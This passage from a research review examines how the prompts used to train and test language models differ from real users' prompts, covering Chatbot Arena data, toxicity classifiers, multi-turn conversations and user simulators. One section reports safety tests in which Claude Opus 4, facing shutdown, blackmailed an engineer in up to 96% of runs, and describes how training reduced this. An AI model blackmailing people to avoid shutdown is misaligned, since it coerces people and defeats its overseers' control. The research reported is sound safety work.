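which still depends on $D$. A three-day itinerary for Paris reveals that somebody asked for one, whether or not the request is in the training text. Deleting LIMA's prompts cost the models about 7 points, while restricting them to one task cost at least 20. What hurt most was the narrow range of requests and answers, not the absence of the prompts themselves.

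An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with responses from Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA. People judged 90% of the answers from a 9-billion-parameter model acceptable, but the models were weaker at following exact requirements. On InFoBench, which splits each request into separate conditions, Llama-3.1-8B met 69% of the conditions after training on Alpaca's responses alone and 77% after training on the instruction-response pairs.

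In one example, the request was for physics exam questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The model trained without prompts put the keywords first and separated them with commas. It would probably write a decent email to a landlord about broken heating but be more likely to miss a 100-word limit. An and colleagues found that such models also format lists less well. They present the method as a way to study pretrained models, not as a practical substitute for instruction tuning.

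### The missing test with labelers' prompts

None of these experiments compares labelers' prompts with users' prompts when one model answers both, though a direct test may exist elsewhere. Magpie's prompts can't substitute for a contractor's because a model wrote them. Ma and colleagues argue that datasets like OpenAssistant simulate real needs imperfectly, but they tested users' prompts only against model-written ones. Their title refers to "human-written" instructions, which also describes Dolly's.

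The closest published comparison is in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which lists AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama-3-8B after training on different datasets. The model scored 4.5 with OpenAssistant, 9.1 with ShareGPT and 14.6 with WildChat. The higher scores may not come from users' prompts, because volunteers wrote OpenAssistant's answers and OpenAI's models wrote the others. WildChat was also more than ten times as large as OpenAssistant.

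Zhu and colleagues pooled prompts from Dolly, OpenAssistant, ShareGPT, WildChat and three other collections, discarded all the responses, and selected the 29,000 most demanding prompts. A model trained on these prompts scored 16.8. If they had trained one model on the labelers' prompts and another on the users', they would have come close to a proper test of whether the difference remains.

They did use a suitable design for preference tuning, though none of the prompts came from labelers or chat logs. Starting from one tuned model, they took 100,000 prompts from each of four collections, had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write five answers to every prompt, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. Three of the collections led to AlpacaEval 2 win rates between 28.5% and 28.9%. The fourth, their own, reached 33.8%, but the starting model had already trained on prompts from that collection.

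The missing experiment could use the 10,000 prompts in No Robots as the labeler-written set and 10,000 English opening messages from WildChat as the user-written set. Each WildChat message would come from a different user, and templates and questions from the tests would be excluded. One model would answer all 20,000 prompts, and the researchers would keep every answer. They would then repeat the procedure with a second response model to see whether the result holds.

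No Robots was built to match the mix of request categories among OpenAI's customers, so this comparison would mainly test how people word a given kind of request and what details they include. Repeating it with Dolly would capture more of the difference in which tasks people think of. Training on No Robots with its original human answers as well would measure the effect of the response model on the same prompts.

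Separating wording from content would be harder. A model could correct the spelling in users' prompts and turn fragments into sentences, and the researchers could train on both versions. But the model couldn't turn "email landlord heating broken" into the labeler's version without inventing the six days, which would change the request.

The test requests should come from a third source, ideally users of another product, and include vague requests and follow-ups. People should judge at least some of the answers. Each model would also need several training runs, because variation between runs could hide a small effect. If retraining changed an MT-Bench score by about 0.1, the difference between two single runs would vary by about 0.14. Averaging five runs of each model would reduce that to about 0.06.

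Apart from the human judges, this would take little money or computing time. Xu and colleagues put the cost of generating examples with a 70-billion-parameter model at $1.10 per thousand in 2024, so 20,000 answers would cost around $22. Feuer and Hegde needed five and a half hours on four GPUs to tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 250,000 conversations. At that rate, tuning it on 10,000 would take about a quarter of an hour.

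## What goes wrong when users' prompts differ from the training prompts?

A model usually does worse on kinds of prompts that were missing from its training data, and its developers may not notice if their tests leave out the same kinds. In several experiments, researchers added the missing kind of prompt to the training data and the model improved. Other studies only compared the results of different tests. They show that testing on invented prompts can lead developers to choose the wrong system, but not that training on users' prompts would have produced a better one.

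### Why the mix of prompts matters

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the prompts that developers use to train or test a model and those it meets in use. Suppose that task type $c$ makes up a share $q_c$ of real use, and that the model's average quality on that type is $a_c$. Its expected quality in use is

$$Q = \sum_c q_c\, a_c.$$

In an invented example, model A scores 80% on questions and 50% on writing, while model B scores 70% on both. On a test where 80% of the prompts are questions, A scores 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74% and beats B's 70%. If 20% of users' prompts are questions, A scores 56% and B still scores 70%. A developer who relied on the test would pick A, which does 14 points worse than B for these users. The models tie when two thirds of the prompts are questions.

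The quality scores also depend on training. Model A may be weak at writing because its training set contained few writing prompts. This weakness matters more when a larger share of users ask for writing.

Users may also ask for the same task differently. Let $p_c$ be the share of type $c$ in the test, and $b_c$ the model's quality on users' own prompts of that type. The gap between use and test is then

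$$\sum_c q_c b_c - \sum_c p_c a_c = \sum_c (q_c - p_c)\, a_c + \sum_c q_c\,(b_c - a_c).$$

The first sum on the right is the effect of the different mix, and the second is the effect of differences within each type, such as vaguer wording. The change of mix lowers A's overall score by 18 points. If vague requests also lower its writing score from 50 to 40, the overall score falls another 8 points, to 48. A developer who knows what users ask for can correct for the mix by reweighting the test results. Measuring the further 8-point drop requires users' prompts, or good imitations of them.

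### Training on Chatbot Arena prompts

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring this effect in training. They tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples coming from Chatbot Arena. The rest came from a private collection that focuses on instruction following, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. Each copy went through about 166,000 examples.

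GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, whose prompts also come from Arena's users. The researchers used MMLU, the test of factual knowledge, to see whether any improvement was general:

| Arena data in the mixture | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The first 30% added 19 points, and going from 30% to 70% added another 7. The researchers trained each mixture only once, but the total 26-point gain is too large to be due to chance.

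The model may have adapted to what people ask for, which is the purpose of training on users' prompts. Or it may have *overfitted*, picking up the peculiarities of one site's prompts without getting better at anything else. According to *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (2025), a commentary on the dispute, the site's organisers see access to Arena data as beneficial because it helps developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people. The commentary itself treats the issue as training on the test task.

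Singh, Nan and colleagues favour the overfitting explanation. They point out that Arena's users tend to be developers and to like puzzles. One released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. Prompts also recur, and 7.3% of those that Cohere's models received through the site in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, or 9% with near-copies included.

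Repetition on that scale can't explain most of the gain. If 9% of the test prompts had near-copies in the training data, and the model went from losing to winning on all of those prompts, the win rate would rise by 9 points, but it rose by 26.

The flat MMLU scores are also weak evidence of overfitting, since fine-tuning rarely adds much knowledge. Feuer and Hegde's models differed far more on open-ended requests than on factual questions. Testing on open-ended requests from another service's users would be more useful. If the copy with 70% Arena data also won there, it would have learned something about users in general.

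The responses may also have contributed if the researchers trained on the competing models' answers, because many of those models were stronger than a 7-billion-parameter model.

LMArena, the organisation that now runs the site, raised a different objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It disputed the claim of a 112% performance gain (the rise from 23.5% to 49.9%) because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts with a model as judge and no human votes. LMArena is right that the experiment didn't measure human votes, since nobody entered the three copies in the live Arena. But Arena-Hard came from the Arena project itself, and its results correlate at 98.6% with the human rankings, so a gain in the live Arena is likely, though perhaps not one of the same size. The NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still reports gains of up to 112% "on ArenaHard".

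Both sides have a stake in this. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters models in the Arena, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard.

The mix of prompts on the site also changes over time. Singh, Nan and colleagues found that the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. To test how such changes affect a ranking, they simulated 2,000 contests between four invented models, with one type of task dominating early and another later. When one model was removed halfway, all four were ranked incorrectly, because the removed model had competed mostly on the old mix. This part of the paper concerns only the testing of models.

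### Moderation tools and chatbot prompts

The same mismatch can affect classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 opening messages that people typed to Vicuna's public demo over two weeks, and judged 7.1% of them toxic. Most earlier work on toxicity relied on social media, where people state their views directly. Chatbot users are more likely to ask for something, and they can ask politely for hateful text.

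The researchers first tested existing tools without retraining them. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7% of the toxic messages and Perspective, a widely used alternative, caught 2.7%. HateBERT, a model trained to detect abusive language, caught 77.3%, but only 6.3% of the messages it flagged were toxic.

They then ran a training experiment. They tuned copies of the same small language model on six older datasets, on all six combined, and on half of ToxicChat, and tested every copy on the other half. The table gives some of the results, with F1 combining precision and recall:

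| Training data | Flagged messages that were toxic | Toxic messages caught | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 20.4% | 61.3% | 30.5 | 80.0% |
| ConvAbuse | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6 | 32.3% |
| Six older datasets combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7 | 5.1% |
| ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1 | 83.5% |

ConvAbuse, the best of the older datasets, covers abuse in conversations with AI, so it is probably the closest to chatbot prompts. Adding the other five datasets to it made the classifier worse, so more text did not help when it was less relevant.

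Some of ToxicChat's advantage comes from its labels. The same four researchers labelled both halves, so a model trained on one half also learned what they counted as toxic, and other datasets may use a different standard. Still, the 20-point lead over ConvAbuse is large, and the low score for the combined datasets suggests that the kind of text also mattered.

### Details that arrive one at a time

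Users often reveal what they want over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* measured how this affects a model's answers by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one original problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the simulated user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts one message at a time.

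The researchers tested 15 models of the time on six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. They ran each instruction ten times in each form. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the details arrived gradually. When the models received the same details as a list in a single message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording wasn't the main cause of the drop.

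The models could often still do the task, but not reliably. Their good runs (the 90th percentile) scored only 16% lower, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models tended to guess the missing details, give a full answer too early, and then stick to it when later messages contradicted the guess. The two reasoning models in the study did no better than the others. Repeating all the earlier details in every message helped somewhat. It raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 when the model got the complete instruction.

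The models may have failed because their training prompts were too complete, but this test doesn't show that. A model also played the user, and according to the paper, its conversations aren't representative of real ones. Few people would spread a snowball problem over five messages. However, in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the same failure.

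Training can apparently recover most of the performance lost when a task is spread over several messages. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used each model as its own teacher. The teacher received the whole task in one message, the student received it over several, and training moved the student's behaviour towards the teacher's. Models from four families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, reached 92–100% of their single-message performance and kept most of their ability on complete prompts. No stronger model supplied the answers, so the improvement must have come from practice with the kind of prompt missing from earlier training.

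That result is hard to reconcile with the strongest claim in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that the drop comes from ambiguity in the conversation, which bigger models or better training alone can't resolve. This is surely true of the early messages, since training can't teach a model how fast Jay's snowballs melt. But in the split-instruction tests all the facts are available by the end, and a model can be trained to wait for them or to revise its answer. The argument is stronger when two users would mean different things by the same words.

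The problem persists in models newer than those in the original study. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026) found the same kind of drop in systems that look up documents before answering. Every search method did worse when the details came gradually, and the best method lost the most points.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used real people instead of a simulated user. Paid participants chatted with a model to answer 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B when the models got the full text of each question directly. Its lead shrank to 9 points when participants asked the questions, or 5 if they had first tried the question themselves.

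The gap between GPT-4o and Llama narrowed because people left out parts of the question, which hurt GPT-4o, and caught some of the reasoning mistakes, which Llama made more often. Direct tests also predicted poorly which questions people would get right with a model's help (the correlation was about 0.45, where the researchers would have expected at least 0.88 if the two accuracies matched). These weren't organic prompts, since participants were paid to work on questions someone else had chosen. But participants wrote the messages themselves, and that alone was enough to reduce the better model's apparent advantage.

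### Invented queries and the choice of a search system

Two 2026 studies tested whether invented queries would lead developers to choose the right search system. Both studied *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's query. Neither trained a language model on the queries, so their results concern testing rather than training.

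Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, studied a chatbot for students at a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology. They used Google's Gemini Notebook to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and collected 322 questions that 89 students had recently needed answered. The students' questions were shorter, averaging 6.8 words compared with 15.7 for the generated ones. For example, one student wrote only "Timetable?", while one of the generated questions was about the administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester.

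They compared three ways of searching. Two look for pages with a similar meaning, and the hybrid method also matches keywords. The scores show how often the right page was among the first five results:

| Search method | Model-written questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning only (ChromaDB) | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Meaning only (Qdrant) | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
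| Hybrid (Qdrant) | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

The hybrid method looks worth its extra time on the model-written questions, but on the students' questions it does no better than a method that takes an eighth as long. The differences in the column for students' questions amount to three questions.

The scores on the students' questions are less informative than they look, because many of the questions are about the same few pages. The academic calendar contained the answers to a quarter of the questions that the researchers could score. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5%, the same as the best search method.

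The change of mix explains only part of the drop, because both sums in the formula contributed. The drop remained when the researchers compared questions within the same category, and it appeared in six of the seven largest shared categories. Students' short questions were harder to match to a page even when they were about the same thing.

The scores also leave out the 49% of students' questions that no fixed page could answer, because they needed live information or details about the student, or were too vague. A generator that starts from documents never produces such questions, so a test built from its output can't show whether the chatbot admits that it doesn't know.

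The students were answering a survey, not using the chatbot, so their questions are only close to organic. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compares 1,000 real user queries from the Danish National Encyclopedia's search logs with three sets of 1,000 model-written queries.

The choice here was how often to use a language model in the search. With a method called HyDE, the model writes an imaginary answer and the software looks for articles that resemble it. This finds articles that a plain search misses, but slows the system down. A *cascade* instead tries a plain search first and uses the model only if that finds nothing.

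On the users' queries, the cascade scored higher than always using HyDE (4.08 against 3.94 on a five-point scale) and took 66 seconds instead of 96. On two of the three model-written sets, always using HyDE scored higher, by 0.05 and 0.14, and on the third the two were practically tied. A developer who tested only on model-written queries might well have chosen HyDE, the worse option for real users.

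Many users typed only the name of a topic, which a plain search can match to an article. HyDE made no difference to the score for 60% of the queries where plain search found something. It made the answer worse about as often as better, and the losses were larger than the gains, because the imaginary article HyDE writes can lead the search to a neighbouring subject.

The paper's main comparison is less convincing. The paper reports that over 90% of model-written queries imply a need for a language model's help, whereas 27.8% of real queries need it. The 27.8% is the share of queries for which plain search found nothing. The reported figures imply that this share was about 40% for one of the model-written sets, so the gap is real but much smaller than 90% versus 28%.

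The scoring rule matters too. The encyclopedia gives no answer when it finds no article, and the researchers gave every such case the lowest score. A system that answered from the model's own knowledge would lose fewer points when a search failed, so the methods might rank differently.

In both studies, a model wrote the queries. Contractors also tend to write complete, well-formed questions, so tests based on their queries could mislead in the same way, but neither study included contractor-written queries.

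### From chat to work with tools

Safety training can miss a whole type of use. Anthropic found this with Claude 4, its main family of models in 2025, in tests that put models in fictional dilemmas. In one test, the model has access to a company's email, which shows that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced this misbehaviour mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. They also considered whether other parts of the training had encouraged the misbehaviour, but further training of this kind made it rarer. Anthropic's shorter version of the report, *Teaching Claude why*, says that chat data had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for models that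 act through tools.

One remedy is to train on prompts like those in the test. The researchers had Claude write dilemmas similar to the test's and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice.

They got an equally large improvement from prompts that looked nothing like the test. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model replies in ordinary chat, without tools. This dataset had only 3 million tokens, against about 30 million for the transcripts. When the researchers left out the step that improved the dataset's responses, the rate rose to 19%. When they left out the step that improved its prompts, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error.

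So the mismatch between chat and agentic work can't be the whole explanation. Training on prompts that resembled the test helped little when the responses only showed good behaviour, while training on chat prompts generalized well when the responses gave reasons. Claude 4's chat data evidently lacked something that other chat data can include.

The form of the prompt still had some effect. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers kept the users' requests unchanged but added descriptions of tools the model never needed and more varied background instructions. Misbehaviour in the dilemmas then fell slightly but significantly faster. A collection of users' messages can't provide this variety on its own, because an agent's developer supplies the tools and background instructions.

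Training directly on test-like prompts had another drawback. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in its blackmail test. The model almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on such dilemmas. The blackmail test alone would not have revealed this difference.

One company ran these experiments on its own models, most of them small or medium-sized. Claude wrote the new prompts, and the report doesn't break down the original chat data by who wrote its prompts. The results therefore concern the type of task and the quality of the responses, and don't compare labelers' prompts with users'. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. A later study of a wider range of simulated workplaces, published on the company's research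 blog, still found concerning behaviour in AI agents.

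## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

A simulated user can partly replace real ones if it has been trained on their messages. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), people preferred an assistant trained with such a simulator to the original assistant in 58% of comparisons. Training with an ordinary assistant model role-playing as a user made no measurable difference.

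A *user simulator* is a model that plays the user's side of a conversation. Developers want simulators because they can write a follow-up to a new reply from the assistant, whereas the user's messages in a recorded conversation are fixed. This is most useful in reinforcement learning over several turns, where the assistant's replies keep changing during training.

### Two ways to build a simulator

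The easier way is to instruct an assistant model to play a user. The instructions usually give it a goal and tell it to behave like a person, for instance by being vague at first and making occasional typos. This requires no data from users.

The other way is to train a model on the user's side of real conversations. Ordinary instruction tuning masks the user's messages and trains the model on the replies, so building a simulator means reversing the mask. Let $u_t$ be the user's $t$-th message, $a_t$ the assistant's reply to it, and $g$ a short description of what the user wants. For a conversation with $T$ user messages, training minimises

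$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=0}^{T} \log p_\theta(u_{t+1} \mid g, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_t, a_t).$$

The last item, $u_{T+1}$, is a special token that ends the conversation, so the model also learns when people leave. In one example Suh and colleagues take from WildChat, a user asks for a website as a PDF, gets a list of steps, asks "Can you do that for me?", and leaves after the chatbot apologises. The loss covers the user's two messages and the end token, but none of the chatbot's text.

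The description $g$ makes the simulator usable for a chosen task. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that a simulator without a goal was hard to direct, while one given every detail repeated those details. They settled on giving it a one-sentence summary of each conversation, written by GPT-4o. For the tenant with the broken heating, the summary might say that the user wants help writing to a landlord, and the simulator would have to invent the six days.

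### Trained users and role-playing assistants

To train their simulators, Naous and colleagues started with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat and removed near-duplicates, including one template that occurred in 81,196 conversations. They kept all of each user's conversations in the same set, whether training, validation or test, which left 343,951 conversations for training. They built the larger of their two models, UserLM-8b, from a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

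They first measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. On user messages from PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4, while the instruction-tuned Llama of the same size had 36.3.

A model tuned on chat logs should predict chat messages well, so the researchers also tested how the simulators behaved. The table compares UserLM-8b with two OpenAI models that had instructions to act like users:

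| Test | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 66.1% | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Words copied from the stated goal | 9.7% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1) | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 0.0% | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Staying in the user's role | 80.2% | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
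| Sticking to the original request | 88.7% | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

In the role test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question in about 61% of cases. In the last test, the assistant couldn't say who sang "I'm a Nut" and suggested exploring unusual musical instruments instead. GPT-4o often accepted the change of subject. Neither test has figures for real users, who sometimes do change the subject, so a higher score isn't necessarily more realistic.

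As a simulated user, GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three of the six tests. Naous and colleagues attribute this to assistant training, which rewards a model for answering whatever it is asked, writing clearly and going along with the other party. A user has to stick to a goal, leave things out and eventually stop replying. GPT-4o almost never ended the conversation, even though its instructions told it how.

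Instruction tuning also made models harder to turn into user simulators. When the researchers started from the instruction-tuned Llama instead of the pretrained one, the detector's confidence that a human wrote the text fell from 80% to 57%, and the simulator was worse at ending conversations.

### Does a realistic user make tasks harder?

Naous and colleagues then used the simulators to give GPT-4o 65 mathematics and programming tasks. GPT-4o solved 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o simulated the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They attribute the drop to UserLM-8b's more realistic conversations.

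Much of the drop in GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant may come from missing facts. On the mathematics problems, where every piece of information was necessary, UserLM-8b revealed 77% of the pieces and the GPT-4o user revealed 97%. The assistant's success rate was 85% with the GPT-4o user and 46% with UserLM-8b. On the programming tasks, the two simulators revealed nearly the same amount, and the rate fell only from 70% to 63%. Real people also leave out necessary facts, as the participants in *ChatBench* did, but this experiment had no human users, so it did not measure how often they do.

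The researchers also stopped UserLM-8b from ending conversations, blocked "I", "You" and "Here" as first words, and discarded verbatim repetitions and messages of more than 25 words. Long messages tended to reveal the whole problem at once, which would have defeated the purpose of a multi-turn test. The 57.4% therefore partly reflects these rules and isn't an estimate of how GPT-4o does with the public.

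### Which simulator trains a better assistant?

A realistic simulator is useful for training only if the resulting assistant serves people better. Suh and colleagues tested this by training copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user. All the simulators in their main comparison came from one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

In each training step, the assistant had five conversations from the same starting point, each with up to five user messages. Two other models scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and training made replies in the higher-scoring conversations more likely. The scoring models had access to the user's goal, but the assistant had to infer it from the messages.

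The researchers built three role-playing users. The first made up the whole conversation from a goal summarised from WildChat. The second opened with a real WildChat user's first message and made up the rest. The third also opened with the real message, but sometimes had traits such as impatience, careless typing or a habit of asking side questions. The trained simulator learned from 268,636 WildChat conversations and also opened with a real message. Another assistant trained without a simulator, by writing single replies at different points in recorded conversations.

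The researchers tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from WildChat users, each with a checklist of about 11 things a good reply should do:

| Practice partner | Opening message | Follow-ups | Checklist items met | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | – | 51.1% | – |
| Role-player | Invented | Role-played | 53.6% | 55.4% |
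| Role-player with real openings | Real | Role-played | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with real openings and personalities | Real | Role-played | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Trained simulator | Real | Written by the trained simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Recorded conversations only | Real | Real | 61.0% | 67.9% |

Replacing the invented openings with real ones raised the score by 3 points. This is useful evidence about organic prompts because the goals, judges and starting model stayed the same and no separate response model was involved. The invented openings covered the same subjects as the real ones, so the gain must come from the wording or the details. For example, a role-player with a one-sentence goal can't reproduce the essay or code that a user pasted in. But a model wrote the invented openings, and a contractor might have written better ones.

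Using follow-ups from the trained simulator instead of role-played ones raised the score by another 4.9 points. Training the simulator on how users continue a conversation therefore helped at least as much as starting with their real prompts.

However, the assistant trained on recorded conversations did nearly as well as the one that practised with the trained simulator. It has an advantage on WildBench because the test, like its training, involves writing one reply to a fixed conversation. In simulated conversations of several turns, the assistant that practised with the trained simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100. Developers who already have a log of conversations therefore gain little on single replies by turning it into a simulator, and the only evidence that doing so helps over whole conversations comes from other simulators.

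### The test with people

For the human study, Suh and colleagues paid 283 participants to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Participants picked a topic from a list and chatted for at least five turns. At each turn they compared two assistants' replies side by side and continued from the reply they preferred.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
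|---|---|---|
| Practised with role-player vs original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Practised with trained simulator vs original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Practised with trained simulator vs practised with role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

This study used the weakest role-player, which invented its own openings. The 57.3% figure therefore reflects the benefits of both real opening prompts and more realistic follow-ups. The researchers didn't test the stronger role-players or the assistant trained on recorded conversations with people.

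The study also covered only writing, which the researchers chose partly to avoid collecting personal information. On WildBench, the trained simulator's largest advantage over the weakest role-player was 12.9 points, in creative writing. The differences for mathematics and coding weren't significant, so people might notice less improvement on those tasks. Each assistant apparently comes from a single training run, so the intervals leave out variation from retraining.

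The assistant that practised with the role-player apparently learned to handle one narrow kind of user, because the role-player's messages were predictable and cooperative. This helps explain why the practice didn't carry over to people. That assistant scored 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with the role-player, but 72.9 with the trained simulator. The assistant that practised with the trained simulator scored 88.7 with the role-player and 82.5 with its own simulator. It also scored 82.8 with a second simulator, trained on later WildChat conversations with different GPT models.

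A larger simulator helped only if it had been trained on users' messages. With trained simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistants met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the checklist items. Using newer and larger models to role-play users without this training made no significant difference.

### How far simulated behaviour is from real behaviour

The role-players in that experiment were open models of moderate size. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares real WildChat users with 24 simulators, including some of the strongest commercial models of early 2026. The researchers extracted each user's goal from 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations, then had every simulator pursue the same goals with a new assistant.

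A language model then described how each user behaved, including how they made requests, gave context and responded to answers, without naming the topic. The researchers embedded the descriptions and sorted them into 500 clusters. If $P(c)$ is the share of real conversations in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones, the *forward* and *backward* Kullback–Leibler divergences are

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_c Q(c) \log \frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}.$$

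The forward divergence is large when the simulator rarely does something that real users often do. The backward divergence is large when it often does something that they rarely do. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares both distributions with their average, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose behaviour is either curt or polite, and real users are curt half the time while a simulator is curt 10% of the time. The forward divergence is then 0.51, the backward divergence is 0.37, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.10.

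The table gives some of the measured Jensen–Shannon divergences:

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.364 | 0.520 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| UserLM-8b (trained) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
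| humanlm-opinion (trained) | 0.247 | 0.531 |

Even the closest simulator differed from real users many times more than two groups of real users differed from each other. When simulating users on coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for alternatives and pointed out errors much as people do, but it did not reproduce their terse, businesslike messages, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm.

These results qualify the finding that stronger assistants make worse users. GPT-5.4 was closer to real users than its smaller versions, and the best commercial role-players beat most of the open ones. But the larger Llama was further from real users than the smaller one, so capability doesn't reliably predict how closely a model resembles them. Nobody in these studies trained an assistant with Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 playing the user, which would show whether a much better role-player can make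 up for the lack of training on real messages.

UserLM-8b came closest on writing, but Mehri and colleagues warn that it was trained on overlapping WildChat data. Some of the measured gap may also come from the assistants. The real users talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a Qwen model, and people adapt to what they are talking to. The comparison between groups of real users doesn't include this difference, so the simulators may look somewhat worse than they are.

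Choosing randomly between two simulators for each conversation reduced the gap slightly. Pairing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 gave 0.226 on coding, and pairing either model with UserLM-8b gave 0.401 on writing.

In a preliminary experiment on writing, a pretrained Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had a divergence from real users of 0.557, compared with 0.609 for the version post-trained as an assistant. This fits the earlier finding that a pretrained model is a better starting point for a simulator, but the experiment covered only one pair of models on one task, and both were still far from real users.

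### What training on real users costs

A trained simulator is harder to control than a role-playing one. A developer can tell a role-player to be an impatient customer with a particular account, a refund request and a list of permitted actions. Such instructions can run to thousands of tokens, and Suh and colleagues expect their trained simulator to struggle with them because it learned to follow only a one-sentence goal. The simulator also tended to repeat itself, so they had it rewrite any message that duplicated the previous one.

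A simulator is also limited by the sample of users it learns from. One trained on WildChat imitates visitors to a single free website, and both *Flipping the Dialogue* and the study with human participants kept only the English conversations. If Zulu speakers or lawyers with confidential contracts hardly appear in the log, the simulator can't show how they would react. Simulation therefore adds more conversations for training but doesn't widen the range of people they represent.

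Another problem is that the simulator learned how people respond to the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and an assistant gradually becomes less like those chatbots as it trains. The assistant may start to produce replies unlike any in the log, get unrealistic responses from the simulator, and learn to exploit them. Suh and colleagues suggest branching short simulations from real conversations or retraining the simulator on fresh user data, though retraining brings back some of the expense that simulation was meant to avoid.

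### Simulators that also rate the answers

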